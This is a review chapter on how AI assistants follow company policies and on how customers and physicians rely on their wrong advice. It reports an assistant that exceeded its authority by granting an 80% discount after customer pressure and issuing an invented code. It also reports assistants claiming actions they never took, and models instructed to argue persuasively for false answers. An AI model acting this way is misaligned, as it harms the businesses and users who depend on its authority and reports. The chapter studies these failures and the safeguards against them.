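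An intermediate result suggests that the control mainly helps with customer confirmation. When the researchers dropped only the ban on direct submission, 9 runs passed. When they also dropped the checks on customer confirmation, 22 did. So 13 runs that were otherwise in order had failed on confirmation, the step that the control guarantees. The control had little effect on compliance with the other rules. An assistant that omits any mention of the letter will do so whether or not it can submit the dispute, and the customer who approves the draft has no reason to know that anything is missing. To guarantee the notice, a bank would need to enforce it too, for instance with software that holds back the draft until the notice has gone out. Approval by an employee is a different safeguard, because an employee may know the rules.

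### Rules with more than one reading

Enforcement requires a clear rule. Amazon accepts returns of most products within 30 days if they are in original or unused condition, but its policy doesn't define "unused". It isn't obvious whether headphones that a customer wore for ten minutes count as unused.

In *DRIP-R*, Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026) found gaps like this in Amazon's policy and wrote 40 return requests that depend on them. They paired each request with ten invented customers and gave all 400 combinations to GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and two open models. A conversation could end in a full or partial refund, a gift card, a replacement, a refusal, an escalation or the customer giving up.

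All four models reached the same result in only 4.2% of cases, and each reached a different one in 13.3%. The same model also often reached different results when run again. The researchers ran 98 of the combinations three times, and two runs agreed 69.5% of the time for GPT-4.1, 34.2% for GPT-5 and 28.6% for gpt-oss-120b. Some of this variation came from the simulated customer, whose wording also changed from run to run.

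Disagreement doesn't show that the models reason badly, since two people who looked at ten of the requests also differed substantially over which results were plausible. It is still a problem for a shop, because one customer may get a refund while another with the same headphones and the same story is refused, and nobody could tell them why. Human staff are inconsistent too, though the researchers didn't test any. But Borkakoty and colleagues point out that organisations have ways to limit this, such as audits, precedent and asking a superior, and that an assistant may operate without them.

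In all four models, assistants instructed to be direct refused the most requests, and those instructed to be very helpful refused the fewest. A deployer who edits an assistant's tone may therefore change how often it grants refunds without meaning to. The customer's personality mattered much less than the assistant's instructions. Outgoing and anxious customers did slightly better and agreeable ones slightly worse, with correlations of around 0.1 or below.

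The researchers tried two remedies on 80 of the combinations. One added an explanation of the ambiguous clauses to the policy, and the other gave the assistant a fixed rule that settled the result. An LLM judge rated both the conversations and the decisions higher with the explanation than with the fixed rule, which sometimes forced a result that contradicted the assistant's reasoning. The ratings measure quality, so they don't show whether the assistants also became more consistent.

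### Customers who push

Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* recounts a February 2026 Reddit post in which the owner of a small UK business asked for legal advice because the assistant on the company's website had offered a customer 80% off. The customer reportedly spent an hour persuading the assistant to create a discount and then to raise it. The first offer was 25%, according to dev.ua, a Ukrainian news site. The assistant produced a discount code, and the customer placed an order for more than £8,000. The ordering system wouldn't accept the code, so the customer paid a deposit and put the code in the order comments. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit, and the customer threatened to sue.

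This account rests on one anonymous post. If it is accurate, the assistant gave in to repeated requests for a discount it had no authority to grant, then presented an invented code as a real one. The ordering system rejected the code, which limited the harm, but an assistant with a working tool for creating discounts could have issued a valid one. A written instruction not to give discounts is weak protection, because a persistent customer can keep trying arguments until one works. A maximum discount set in the ordering software applies however long the conversation lasts. Whether the company has to honour such a promise is a separate legal question.

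Most pressure is more ordinary and comes from people with a real grievance. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) introduces ServiceBench, a test with 2,500 scenarios based on complaints that customers sent to companies on X. The simulated customer starts with a short complaint and reveals the rest depending on how the assistant responds.

The assistants often offered money before the customer had fully explained what happened. Qwen3-32B made its first offer in its first reply in 92% of conversations, GPT-4o mini in 63% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 31%. By the first offer, customers had given on average between 19% and 26% of the information they had to share. When the researchers gave assistants the customer's full account at the start, the assistants handled the complaints better and offered somewhat more, so the early offers weren't necessarily too generous.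 They look more like guesses made to close the complaint.

The assistants also tended to concede too much to aggressive customers. They waited for passive customers to volunteer information instead of asking for it, so a customer who doesn't push may get less help with an equally serious problem.

Two remedies worked in the test. A written procedure for handling complaints raised GPT-5's average score from 3.45 to 3.92 out of 5, but adding examples of past cases to the procedure lowered it to 3.58. The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on good conversations and then on pairs of better and worse replies. This raised its score from 2.95 to 3.58, compared with 3.44 for GPT-5 on the same scenarios, and cut the compensation it offered by almost half. Developers and deployers can therefore change the tendency to pay early.

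ServiceBench includes no company policies, so it can't show whether an offer broke a rule. It also doesn't compare assistants with human staff, and another model, GPT-5, did most of the grading.

### Letting software control the order of steps

In all of these tests, the model decides what to do next. A deployer can instead have ordinary software choose each step, while the model talks to the customer and fills in the details. Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement in *Beyond IVR*, using the JourneyBench benchmark. They work at Observe.AI, which runs such assistants for call centres and so has an interest in the result.

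Balaji and colleagues represent a procedure as a map of steps. A loan application, for example, goes through an identity check, a credit check and a risk assessment before the decision. In one version of the assistant, the model has every tool, and its instructions contain the whole map, written as "if" and "then" rules. In the other, it gets only the current step and the tools for that step. When a tool returns a result, such as "risk level: acceptable", the software looks up the next step. The model can't approve a loan before the risk assessment because it doesn't yet have the tool to do so.

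The benchmark has 703 conversations in online shopping, loans and telecommunications. A conversation scores zero if any tool call is missing, unnecessary or out of order. Otherwise, its score is the share of details the assistant entered correctly. When software controlled the steps, GPT-4o's average score rose from 0.564 to 0.717. The cheaper GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.649 with the software control, higher than GPT-4o without it.

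| Situation | GPT-4o, whole procedure at once | GPT-4o, one step at a time | GPT-4o-mini, whole procedure at once | GPT-4o-mini, one step at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 0.871 | 0.873 | 0.720 | 0.718 |
| A tool fails | 0.511 | 0.857 | 0.326 | 0.816 |
| A required detail is missing | 0.309 | 0.530 | 0.263 | 0.414 |

The gain varied by model and by whether something went wrong. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, controlling the steps made almost no difference when everything worked, but a large difference when something went wrong. The two weaker models in the comparison gained even when everything worked. Claude 3.5 Haiku's score rose from 0.234 to 0.504 and Llama 3.3's from 0.237 to 0.311. Models given the whole procedure often carried on after a failed tool call or without a detail they needed, but they stopped more often when given one step at a time. The method requires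 somebody to map the procedure correctly, including what should happen when a step fails, and the benchmark's procedures are unusually tidy because the researchers created them as maps.

All four models in the comparison date from 2024, so stronger models might no longer need the help. The best recent evidence on this is indirect and comes from *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026), by Laskar, Singh and colleagues at Dialpad, which sells phone and customer-service software. They extracted procedures from about 350,000 real customer calls and used them to write 500 test scenarios. Each of 17 models got a written procedure and a set of tools, and had to keep track of the steps itself.

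GPT-5.4 did best. It passed all of the automatic checks in 90.6% of its conversations. These checks cover whether the assistant called the required tools, recovered if it tried to use a tool it didn't have, and ended the conversation. Five LLM judges also assessed whether it had followed the procedure and whether it had claimed actions it never took. On average they passed 45.0% of its conversations, with the strictest judge passing 33.8% and the most lenient 58.6%. GPT-5.4 averaged 4.68 out of 5 for staying within its limits and 3.51 for following the workflow, so missed or mishandled steps were a bigger problem than forbidden actions.

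These figures may understate what strong models can do. The researchers kept the models' reasoning to a minimum where they could. They chose scenarios that GPT-5.5, which wasn't one of the 17 models, had handled successfully. The judges often disagreed with one another, and nobody compared their verdicts with those of human reviewers.

Laskar and colleagues didn't test controlling the steps with software, so we don't know how much it would have helped. Their results do show that a much stronger model than GPT-4o still makes mistakes in realistic procedures, so there is room for improvement. The gain from controlling the steps will probably shrink as models make fewer mistakes, and the GPT-5.4 results in CXBench suggest that a control helps mainly with the steps it covers. Measuring the gain would require running a current model with and without this control on cases where a tool fails or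 a detail is missing. In the meantime, controlling the steps is a sensible precaution for procedures where skipping a step has serious consequences, since in JourneyBench it didn't hurt GPT-4o's performance when everything went well.

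## How customers and other lay users rely on wrong advice

When an assistant tells a customer that she has 30 days to return a sale coat, instead of 14, she loses money if she believes the answer and waits too long, but not if she looks up the rule first. The damage from wrong answers therefore depends on both how often assistants give them and how often people accept them.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

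Over-reliance means accepting the assistant's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong advice that people accept, and the under-reliance rate is the share of right advice that they reject. A customer who accepts all the advice has an over-reliance rate of 100% and an under-reliance rate of zero, however accurate the assistant is.

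The arithmetic is simplest for a question with two possible answers, such as whether a fare is refundable, because a customer who rejects wrong advice then ends up with the right answer. If the assistant is right with probability a, and o and u are the rates of over-reliance and under-reliance, the customer's final accuracy is

a × (1 − u) + (1 − a) × (1 − o).

Suppose an airline replaces its assistant with a better one, and customers come to trust it more. These numbers are invented:

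| | Old assistant | New assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant is right | 70% | 90% |
| Under-reliance | 20% | 5% |
| Over-reliance | 50% | 85% |
| Customer ends up right, all cases | 71% | 87% |
| Customer ends up right when the assistant is wrong | 50% | 15% |

Customers as a whole do better with the new assistant, because the number who accept a wrong answer falls from 150 to 85 in every 1,000 conversations. But of the 100 customers who get a wrong answer from the new assistant, only 15 end up right. If 60 of them would have been right by looking up the rule themselves, the new assistant has left this group much worse off, and the airline won't see that in its average across all customers.

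When there are more than two possible answers, final accuracy is lower, because someone who rejects one wrong answer may choose another.

### Doubting, checking and relying

Before acting on an answer, a person may doubt it and may check it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews the research on these steps and argues that studies often conflate them. For example, a customer who is wrongly told she has 30 days to return a sale coat might doubt the answer because shops often treat sale items differently. She might then check the returns page but miss the error because she reads the general rule and overlooks the separate one for sales. Or she might doubt the answer but not check it, and still rely on it by keeping the coat for three weeks.

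Customers may doubt an answer because it contradicts something they already know, or because they know that assistants often get prices or policy clauses wrong. But a fluent wrong answer looks much like a right one. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians rated answers to patients' questions and saw clear differences in quality between ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Ten laypeople rated all three favourably, with little difference between them. With so few raters, this is only weak evidence that lay users can't judge quality from the text.

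Blanchard and colleagues tabulated 18 studies, all of which examine whether people relied on the advice, but only six examine whether people checked it and two whether they doubted it. When a warning reduces reliance, it is therefore often unclear whether people checked the advice more or just ignored more of it, good and bad. In one of the 18 studies, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded what 77 people did while using an assistant whose answers contained planted errors. Those who relied on it heavily copied whole paragraphs without first trying to understand the task, and accepted errors even after hesitating over them.

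Customer satisfaction is a poor guide to whether people are relying on wrong advice. In a car-buying experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues (2025), people were more satisfied with language-model search than with ordinary search, even when it led them to less accurate decisions.

Studies of customers using a company's own assistant are rare. Most evidence comes from people using general assistants for puzzles, quizzes, searches and invented medical cases. Real customers might rely on a company's assistant more, because it represents the company, or less, because their own money is at stake.

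### Advice that is wrong every time

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments testing whether people stop listening to an assistant that keeps getting things wrong. Participants answered 30 hard two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

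In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for an assigned answer whether or not it was true. Throughout the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer with some participants and the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's original answer. The table shows how often it persuaded the participant in that last conversation.

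| Participant's original answer | Feedback after each conversation | Adviser right four times | Adviser wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they relied less on the adviser that had misled them. Without that feedback, its record made no difference to how much they relied on it. After talking to the misleading adviser, 48% of participants abandoned a correct answer they had felt sure about (95% confident, on average). With the helpful adviser, 38% did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

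Feedback about the adviser's mistakes didn't fully stop people from relying on it either. Participants who had just seen it get four answers wrong rated its reliability 2.5 out of 7, but 61% of them still followed its advice on a question they were unsure about.

A good record also made people more likely to believe a later error, as in the airline example. Among participants who had been getting feedback, a false last answer persuaded 96% of those whose adviser had been right four times, compared with 71% of those whose adviser had been right twice. These groups were small, with 24 and 21 people respectively.

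Participants could sometimes spot a false claim. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, without feedback, the adviser persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. But those who resisted the false claims were no warier of the adviser in the last conversation. A customer may likewise reject one wrong answer and still trust the next.

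For the fourth experiment, the researchers recruited adults online, replaced GPT-4.5 with GPT-5 and compared it with human advisers. GPT-5 led participants to its assigned answer in 83% of conversations, and the human advisers did so in 65%. The human advisers were other participants with no special knowledge of the questions, so this doesn't show that people trust an assistant more than trained staff. In the first conversation, before GPT-5 had a track record, it persuaded 83% of those who disagreed with it. Trust seems to start high and fall only when people see evidence of errors.

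The main limitation of these experiments is that the advisers were instructed to persuade. A company's assistant that has misread a policy usually isn't instructed to defend the mistake, so its advice may be easier to resist. The participants in the first three experiments were also students at one university who weren't paid for accuracy and attended only one session each. But they were warned that the adviser might be wrong and told to think critically, which is more than many customers are told.

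Customers rarely get the kind of feedback that helped. The customer with the coat finds out that the advice was wrong on day 20, when the shop refuses to take it back, which is too late to help with this purchase. Someone who is wrongly told that they don't qualify for a fee refund may never find out.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues had to choose an answer, but outside the laboratory people can also decide that they don't know enough to act. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on that decision, with 3,132 participants.

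Researchers asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and let them decline to answer any question. Some participants could get advice from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model. The researchers chose these questions because the model got them wrong almost every time. In the first experiment, people without access to the model declined 36% of the questions, and people with access declined 6%. In a repeat with stored wrong answers, the figures were 44% and 3%.

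The last three experiments added payments for some participants, who earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table shows the last two experiments, in which these participants saw a reminder of the terms with every question.

| Advice and payment | Declined, no assistant | Declined, with assistant | Right, no assistant | Right, with assistant |
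|---|---|---|---|---|
| On request, no payment | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| On request, payment | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Shown automatically, no payment | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Shown automatically, payment | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with the assistant answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have given up correct answers for wrong advice. They were also more confident in the one experiment that measured confidence, where the average with no money at stake was 75.9 out of 100 with the assistant and 29.6 without it.

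With payment, participants asked for advice less often (4.5 times in six questions instead of 5.3) and more of their answers were right, but they still declined far fewer questions than people without the assistant. Payment followed the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose for language models, with a penalty of one point, so answering raises expected earnings only for someone who is more than 50% likely to be right. Based on the averages in the second row, a person without the assistant would lose about half a cent per question and a person with it about six cents.

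The films are an unusual subject, the payments were small, and the researchers didn't record whether participants looked anything up elsewhere. The main limitation is that the advice was nearly always wrong, so the results can't show how often people using a good assistant would decline to answer. The results are also little guide to the accuracy of current models. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often got five of the six questions right, and all three failed on the hardest.

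### Following an assistant that is right half the time

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, mixed right and wrong advice, which makes it possible to measure how often people follow each. Participants solved seven puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The obvious answer for the price of the ball is ten cents, but the right answer is five. An assistant running on GPT-4o was available for each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the obvious wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

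In the first experiment, with 359 people, those who had the assistant consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Whether or not they consulted it, people with the assistant solved 71.0% of the puzzles it had right and 31.5% of those it had wrong. People without an assistant solved 45.8%. Those with the assistant were also more confident, at 77% compared with 65%, although about half of its advice was wrong.

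A 30-second limit lowered accuracy on the puzzles. Under this limit, people who used the assistant at least twice got 71.3% of the puzzles right when its answer was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. A customer in a hurry may therefore be especially dependent on the quality of the advice.

Another experiment combined payment for right answers with immediate feedback. Over-reliance fell from 80% to 58%, and under-reliance fell from 12% to 8%. People became better at telling good advice from bad, instead of just rejecting more advice. The experiment can't separate the effect of the payment from that of the feedback.

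Shaw and Nave call the general pattern "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. However, they counted every acceptance of a wrong answer as surrender without observing how hard people had thought about it, so someone who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing counted the same as someone who copied the answer. The wrong answers were also ones that people tend to find convincing even without an AI suggesting them.

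### When following the assistant is reasonable

Following an assistant that is usually right can still be rational, even though it sometimes leads to a mistake. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be the best choice, and their results support this. Participants with access to an assistant that was right about half the time scored roughly 51% on average, compared with 46% for people on their own. If participants behaved the same way whatever the assistant's accuracy, access to it would raise their average score if it was right more than about 36% of the time.

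In the airline example, a customer who always followed the new assistant would be right 90% of the time. The customers in the table sometimes overruled it and were right 87% of the time. They caught some of its errors but rejected more good advice than bad.

The advice in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiment was usually wrong, which they say rules out sensible delegation. But the participants didn't know how often it was wrong, and someone whose assistant normally gives good answers had some reason to trust it about a film. Even the participants who gave up correct answers in Jones and colleagues' experiment had an excuse, since 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. These experiments clearly show that relying on an assistant can do harm, but they are weaker evidence that it is foolish.

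However, the objection holds only if people have a fair idea of how often the assistant is right about the kind of question they are asking. Participants who received no feedback followed a consistently wrong adviser as readily as a consistently right one. A customer whose assistant has tracked ten parcels correctly, for example, has learned little about whether it can explain a cancellation fee.

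How much a customer should check also depends on what an error costs. Suppose an assistant is right 95% of the time and a check would catch 80% of its errors. For a $5 mistake, checking saves 20 cents on average (0.05 × 0.8 × $5), which is hardly worth a minute. For a $300 mistake, it saves $12. A customer can reasonably believe the assistant about a delivery charge but still look up the rule before cancelling a flight.

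People treated the same advice differently when they were paid, so at least some of the reliance in these experiments came from a lack of effort, which is sensible when nothing is at stake. Customers with real money at stake may therefore be more careful than unpaid participants, but paid participants still followed a great deal of bad advice.

If most customers have good reason to believe the assistant, the deployer can't count on them to catch its errors. Unlike an individual customer, the deployer can see how often the assistant is wrong about fares or refunds.

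### Medical questions from the public

Accepting wrong advice is only one way people can do badly with an assistant. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK invented medical cases, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache. Participants decided what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

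The researchers also gave the complete cases directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full case | Named one when talking to a participant | Chose the right course of action, given the full case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants using these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did better at naming conditions and about equally well at choosing what to do.

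Part of the loss came before the model gave any advice, because participants left out important information. This happened in the first message of 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, and more symptoms came up later in only seven of those. The models also responded inconsistently. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one got advice to lie down in a dark room while the other got the correct advice to seek emergency care.

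The models named a relevant condition in at least about two thirds of the conversations, but in roughly half of those cases the participant's final answer included no relevant condition. This looks like under-reliance, but participants also had trouble telling which suggestions to keep. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of them were right. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 39% were right, so participants did little better than picking from the suggestions at random.

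All three models are now old. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (October 2026) named Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna as the free models that laypeople were most likely to use for self-diagnosis. Newer models are probably better at judging a complete case, but several 2026 tests without human users suggest that incomplete descriptions are still a problem.

*CARE-Bench* (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5, on patients' descriptions of their symptoms. Even with instructions designed to help, the models on average recognised only 33.5% of the cases in which they needed to ask for more information. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), six leading models judged how urgently patients needed care, and 81.8% of their judgements fell within the accepted range. When the cases gave only symptoms, errors tended slightly towards underestimating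 the urgency. The models underestimated the urgency of 16.7% to 50.0% of emergencies, depending on how the researchers presented the cases and asked for the answer.

That sensitivity to format also makes alarming headline figures hard to interpret, such as the finding that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for health questions, underestimated 51.6% of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* points out that this figure combines many versions of each case, and that the service underestimated one emergency out of four on the basic versions. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) compared three models on questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three sometimes underestimated the urgency.

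None of these tests shows whether people now do better with an assistant than without one. A newer model could ask better questions and still give users a list of possible conditions that they can't choose between. Researchers need to repeat the experiment by Bean and colleagues with current models and real people to find out.

### Warnings, sources and other help for users

The cheapest way for deployers to try to make customers more careful is a general warning that the assistant can make mistakes, but this measure has the weakest support in the review by Blanchard and colleagues. In a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues (2026), a standard "ChatGPT can make mistakes" notice didn't change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Telling people in advance why AI is an unreliable source lowered their general trust in AI but didn't reduce the influence of specific false claims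 (Spearing and colleagues, 2025). A general warning doesn't help people decide which answer to doubt, and the company may also be advertising the same assistant as reliable.

In a large experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025), people relied less on wrong answers that came with sources, probably because links make checking easier. But the customer in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* relied on wrong advice that came with a link. A link to the exact clause is probably more useful than one to a long page of conditions.

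In the same experiment, explanations without sources made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, think the answers were better, and ask fewer follow-up questions. When a wrong explanation contradicted itself, people relied on it less, so explanations can expose errors that readers can notice. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had earlier found that explanations can reduce over-reliance on simulated advice about solving mazes. People can check a route through a maze by tracing it, but they can't check an explanation of a refund rule without seeing the rule.

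An assistant can also state how sure it is. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimate how accurate language models are, and that they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording matched the model's internal confidence. This requires the model to have a useful measure of its own confidence, and the tests by Kalai and colleagues give some reason to doubt that it does. A deployer should test whether answers marked "I'm fairly sure" are right more often before showing that wording to customers.

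Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that forced reflection, which makes people do some work before they can accept an answer, can reduce over-reliance in decisions about nutrition. Bo and colleagues (2025) gave 400 people logic and estimation problems and tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some settings, but people generally didn't get better at separating good advice from bad, and some became more confident after a poor decision.

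A measure that makes people reject more advice of every kind can easily lower their accuracy. With two possible answers, it helps only if

(1 − a) × (fall in over-reliance) > a × (rise in under-reliance).

If an assistant is right 90% of the time, over-reliance has to fall by more than nine points for every point that under-reliance rises for customers' accuracy to improve. If the airline adds a reflection step that cuts over-reliance from 85% to 65% but raises under-reliance from 5% to 15%, customers' accuracy drops from 87% to 80%. The step could still be worthwhile for decisions where accepting a wrong answer does far more harm than rejecting a right one, such as whether to ignore chest pain, but it would be a bad idea for questions about opening hours.

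Feedback was probably the most useful feature of the experiments by Jones and colleagues and by Shaw and Nave. A deployer can't tell customers after every answer whether it was right, but when it finds a false answer in its logs, it can contact the people who received it before they act on it.

Describing where an assistant tends to fail is more precise than giving a general warning, and Cabrera and colleagues (2023) found that such descriptions helped people detect errors and rely on AI more appropriately in three kinds of task. The approach looks promising, but the evidence is limited and predates today's assistants. No study in the review by Blanchard and colleagues compared, within one experiment, how closely people examine different kinds of content, such as prices and opening hours. A shop that knows its assistant often gets sale items wrong could show a note beside those answers with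 a link to the relevant rule. It could also have the assistant quote the rule or pass the question to an employee, so that the customer wouldn't need to notice anything.

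## How professionals rely on assistants' recommendations

Professionals are better placed than customers to catch an assistant's mistakes, but they still follow wrong advice and ignore a lot of advice that would have helped. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can compare a decision with a known diagnosis.

### Following wrong suggestions and missing what the machine missed

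Automation bias, or relying too much on a machine's suggestions, can lead to two kinds of error. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) defines a commission error as following wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, and an omission error as failing to act because the machine gave no prompt. A physician makes a commission error by prescribing the penicillin an assistant recommends although the patient's chart lists an allergy to it, and an omission error by overlooking a blood clot because it isn't on the assistant's list of possible diagnoses.

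Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. In one experiment, every pilot who received a false alert to shut down an engine shut it down. In interviews, the same pilots said they would only have reduced the engine's power to idle, so professionals' accounts of their own caution may not reliably predict what they do.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested radiologists for commission errors in an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026). Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

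| Radiologists | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists got more than half of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The table compares wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with no suggestion, so part of the drop comes from losing whatever help a right suggestion gave. No patient's care depended on the ratings, and Sánchez notes that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than in systems hospitals use.

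Omission errors are harder to study because nothing appears on the screen. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, ten people who read screening mammograms for Britain's National Health Service assessed the same 60 examinations twice, once with an AI's help and once alone. Where the AI had overlooked a cancer, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 39% with the AI and 71% without it. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

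When the AI makes fewer mistakes, the overall result can be good. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers found between screenings were no more common with the AI. Radiologists may well have followed some wrong suggestions, but the AI helped more than it harmed overall.

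Some of what looks like automation bias may have little to do with machines. Gaube and colleagues gave physicians wrong advice attributed to either an AI or a human expert, and it lowered their accuracy by a similar amount under both attributions. People had written all of the advice (*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, 2026). Physicians might therefore still follow bad advice if a hospital replaced its assistant with a telephone line to a colleague.

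### Deliberately wrong advice from a language model

The experiment by Dratsch and colleagues gave participants a suggested rating as advice. A conversational assistant also gives reasons in fluent prose, which might make a wrong suggestion more convincing. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) designed a randomised trial, *Trust or Verify?*, to measure what happens when such an assistant is wrong. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically.

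Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to look at recommendations from GPT-4o. One group got the model's recommendations unchanged. For the other group, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in then scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

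*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians with the unchanged advice scored 84.9% on average and those with the flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Their top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the unchanged advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT.

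These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the cases in the flawed group had no planted error. If the errors didn't affect performance on those three cases, physicians lost about 28 points on the cases where the advice was wrong. Every physician had access to an assistant, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. All the physicians had also been trained, so, as Sánchez points out, the trial shows that training didn't prevent the harm but not that training is useless.

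*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial with a similar design, using ChatGPT-5.1 and 72 trained physicians. All of them could see ChatGPT's recommendations, which contained errors in three of the six cases. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and an accuracy rating and coloured traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families. Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those without them (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

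The traffic light applies to a specific recommendation, which is an advantage over the general warnings that did little for lay users. But the researchers had planted the errors, which may have been easy for other models to detect. Those models could miss an error that ChatGPT makes on its own, for example because a disease is rare in all the models' training text, and the error would then get a green light.

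*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared 736 answers that 46 physicians gave with and without a language model. Accuracy was 70.8% without the model and 82.6% with it. When a physician was wrong alone and the model was right, the physician adopted its answer 64.3% of the time. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 64.6% of the time and was wrongly persuaded about a third of the time. Accuracy still rose overall because the model's answers corrected physicians more often than they misled them.

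Citations changed this balance a great deal.

| Conflict between physician and model | No supporting citation | Supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: adopted the model's answer | 34% | 77% |
| Physician right, model wrong: kept their own answer | 92% | 35% |

Physicians followed both good and bad advice more often when it came with a citation. Lay users in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, however, relied less on wrong answers when these came with sources. Physicians may have reacted differently because they took a reference to the medical literature as evidence in itself, without opening it. The questions with supporting citations may also have differed from the others, so the citations may not explain the whole increase among physicians.

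### An assistant in Kenyan clinics

Experiments with planted errors show what can happen, but not how often it happens with real patients. The best evidence on frequency comes from Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who complete a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, see most patients. In 2024, they could press a button in the electronic patient record to send their notes to GPT-4o and get advice on diagnosis, tests and treatment.

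For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. For each visit, the panel compared the officer's original notes, the system's advice and the final notes. It rated 99% of the advice as consistent with local guidelines and found hallucinations in 3.4%. In one case, the model expanded "FGC", which meant "fair general condition", to "female genital circumcision".

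The panel found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%), most often an unsuitable drug. In 67 of these visits, the final notes fully or partly reflected the harmful recommendation. Follow-up found no patients harmed as a result.

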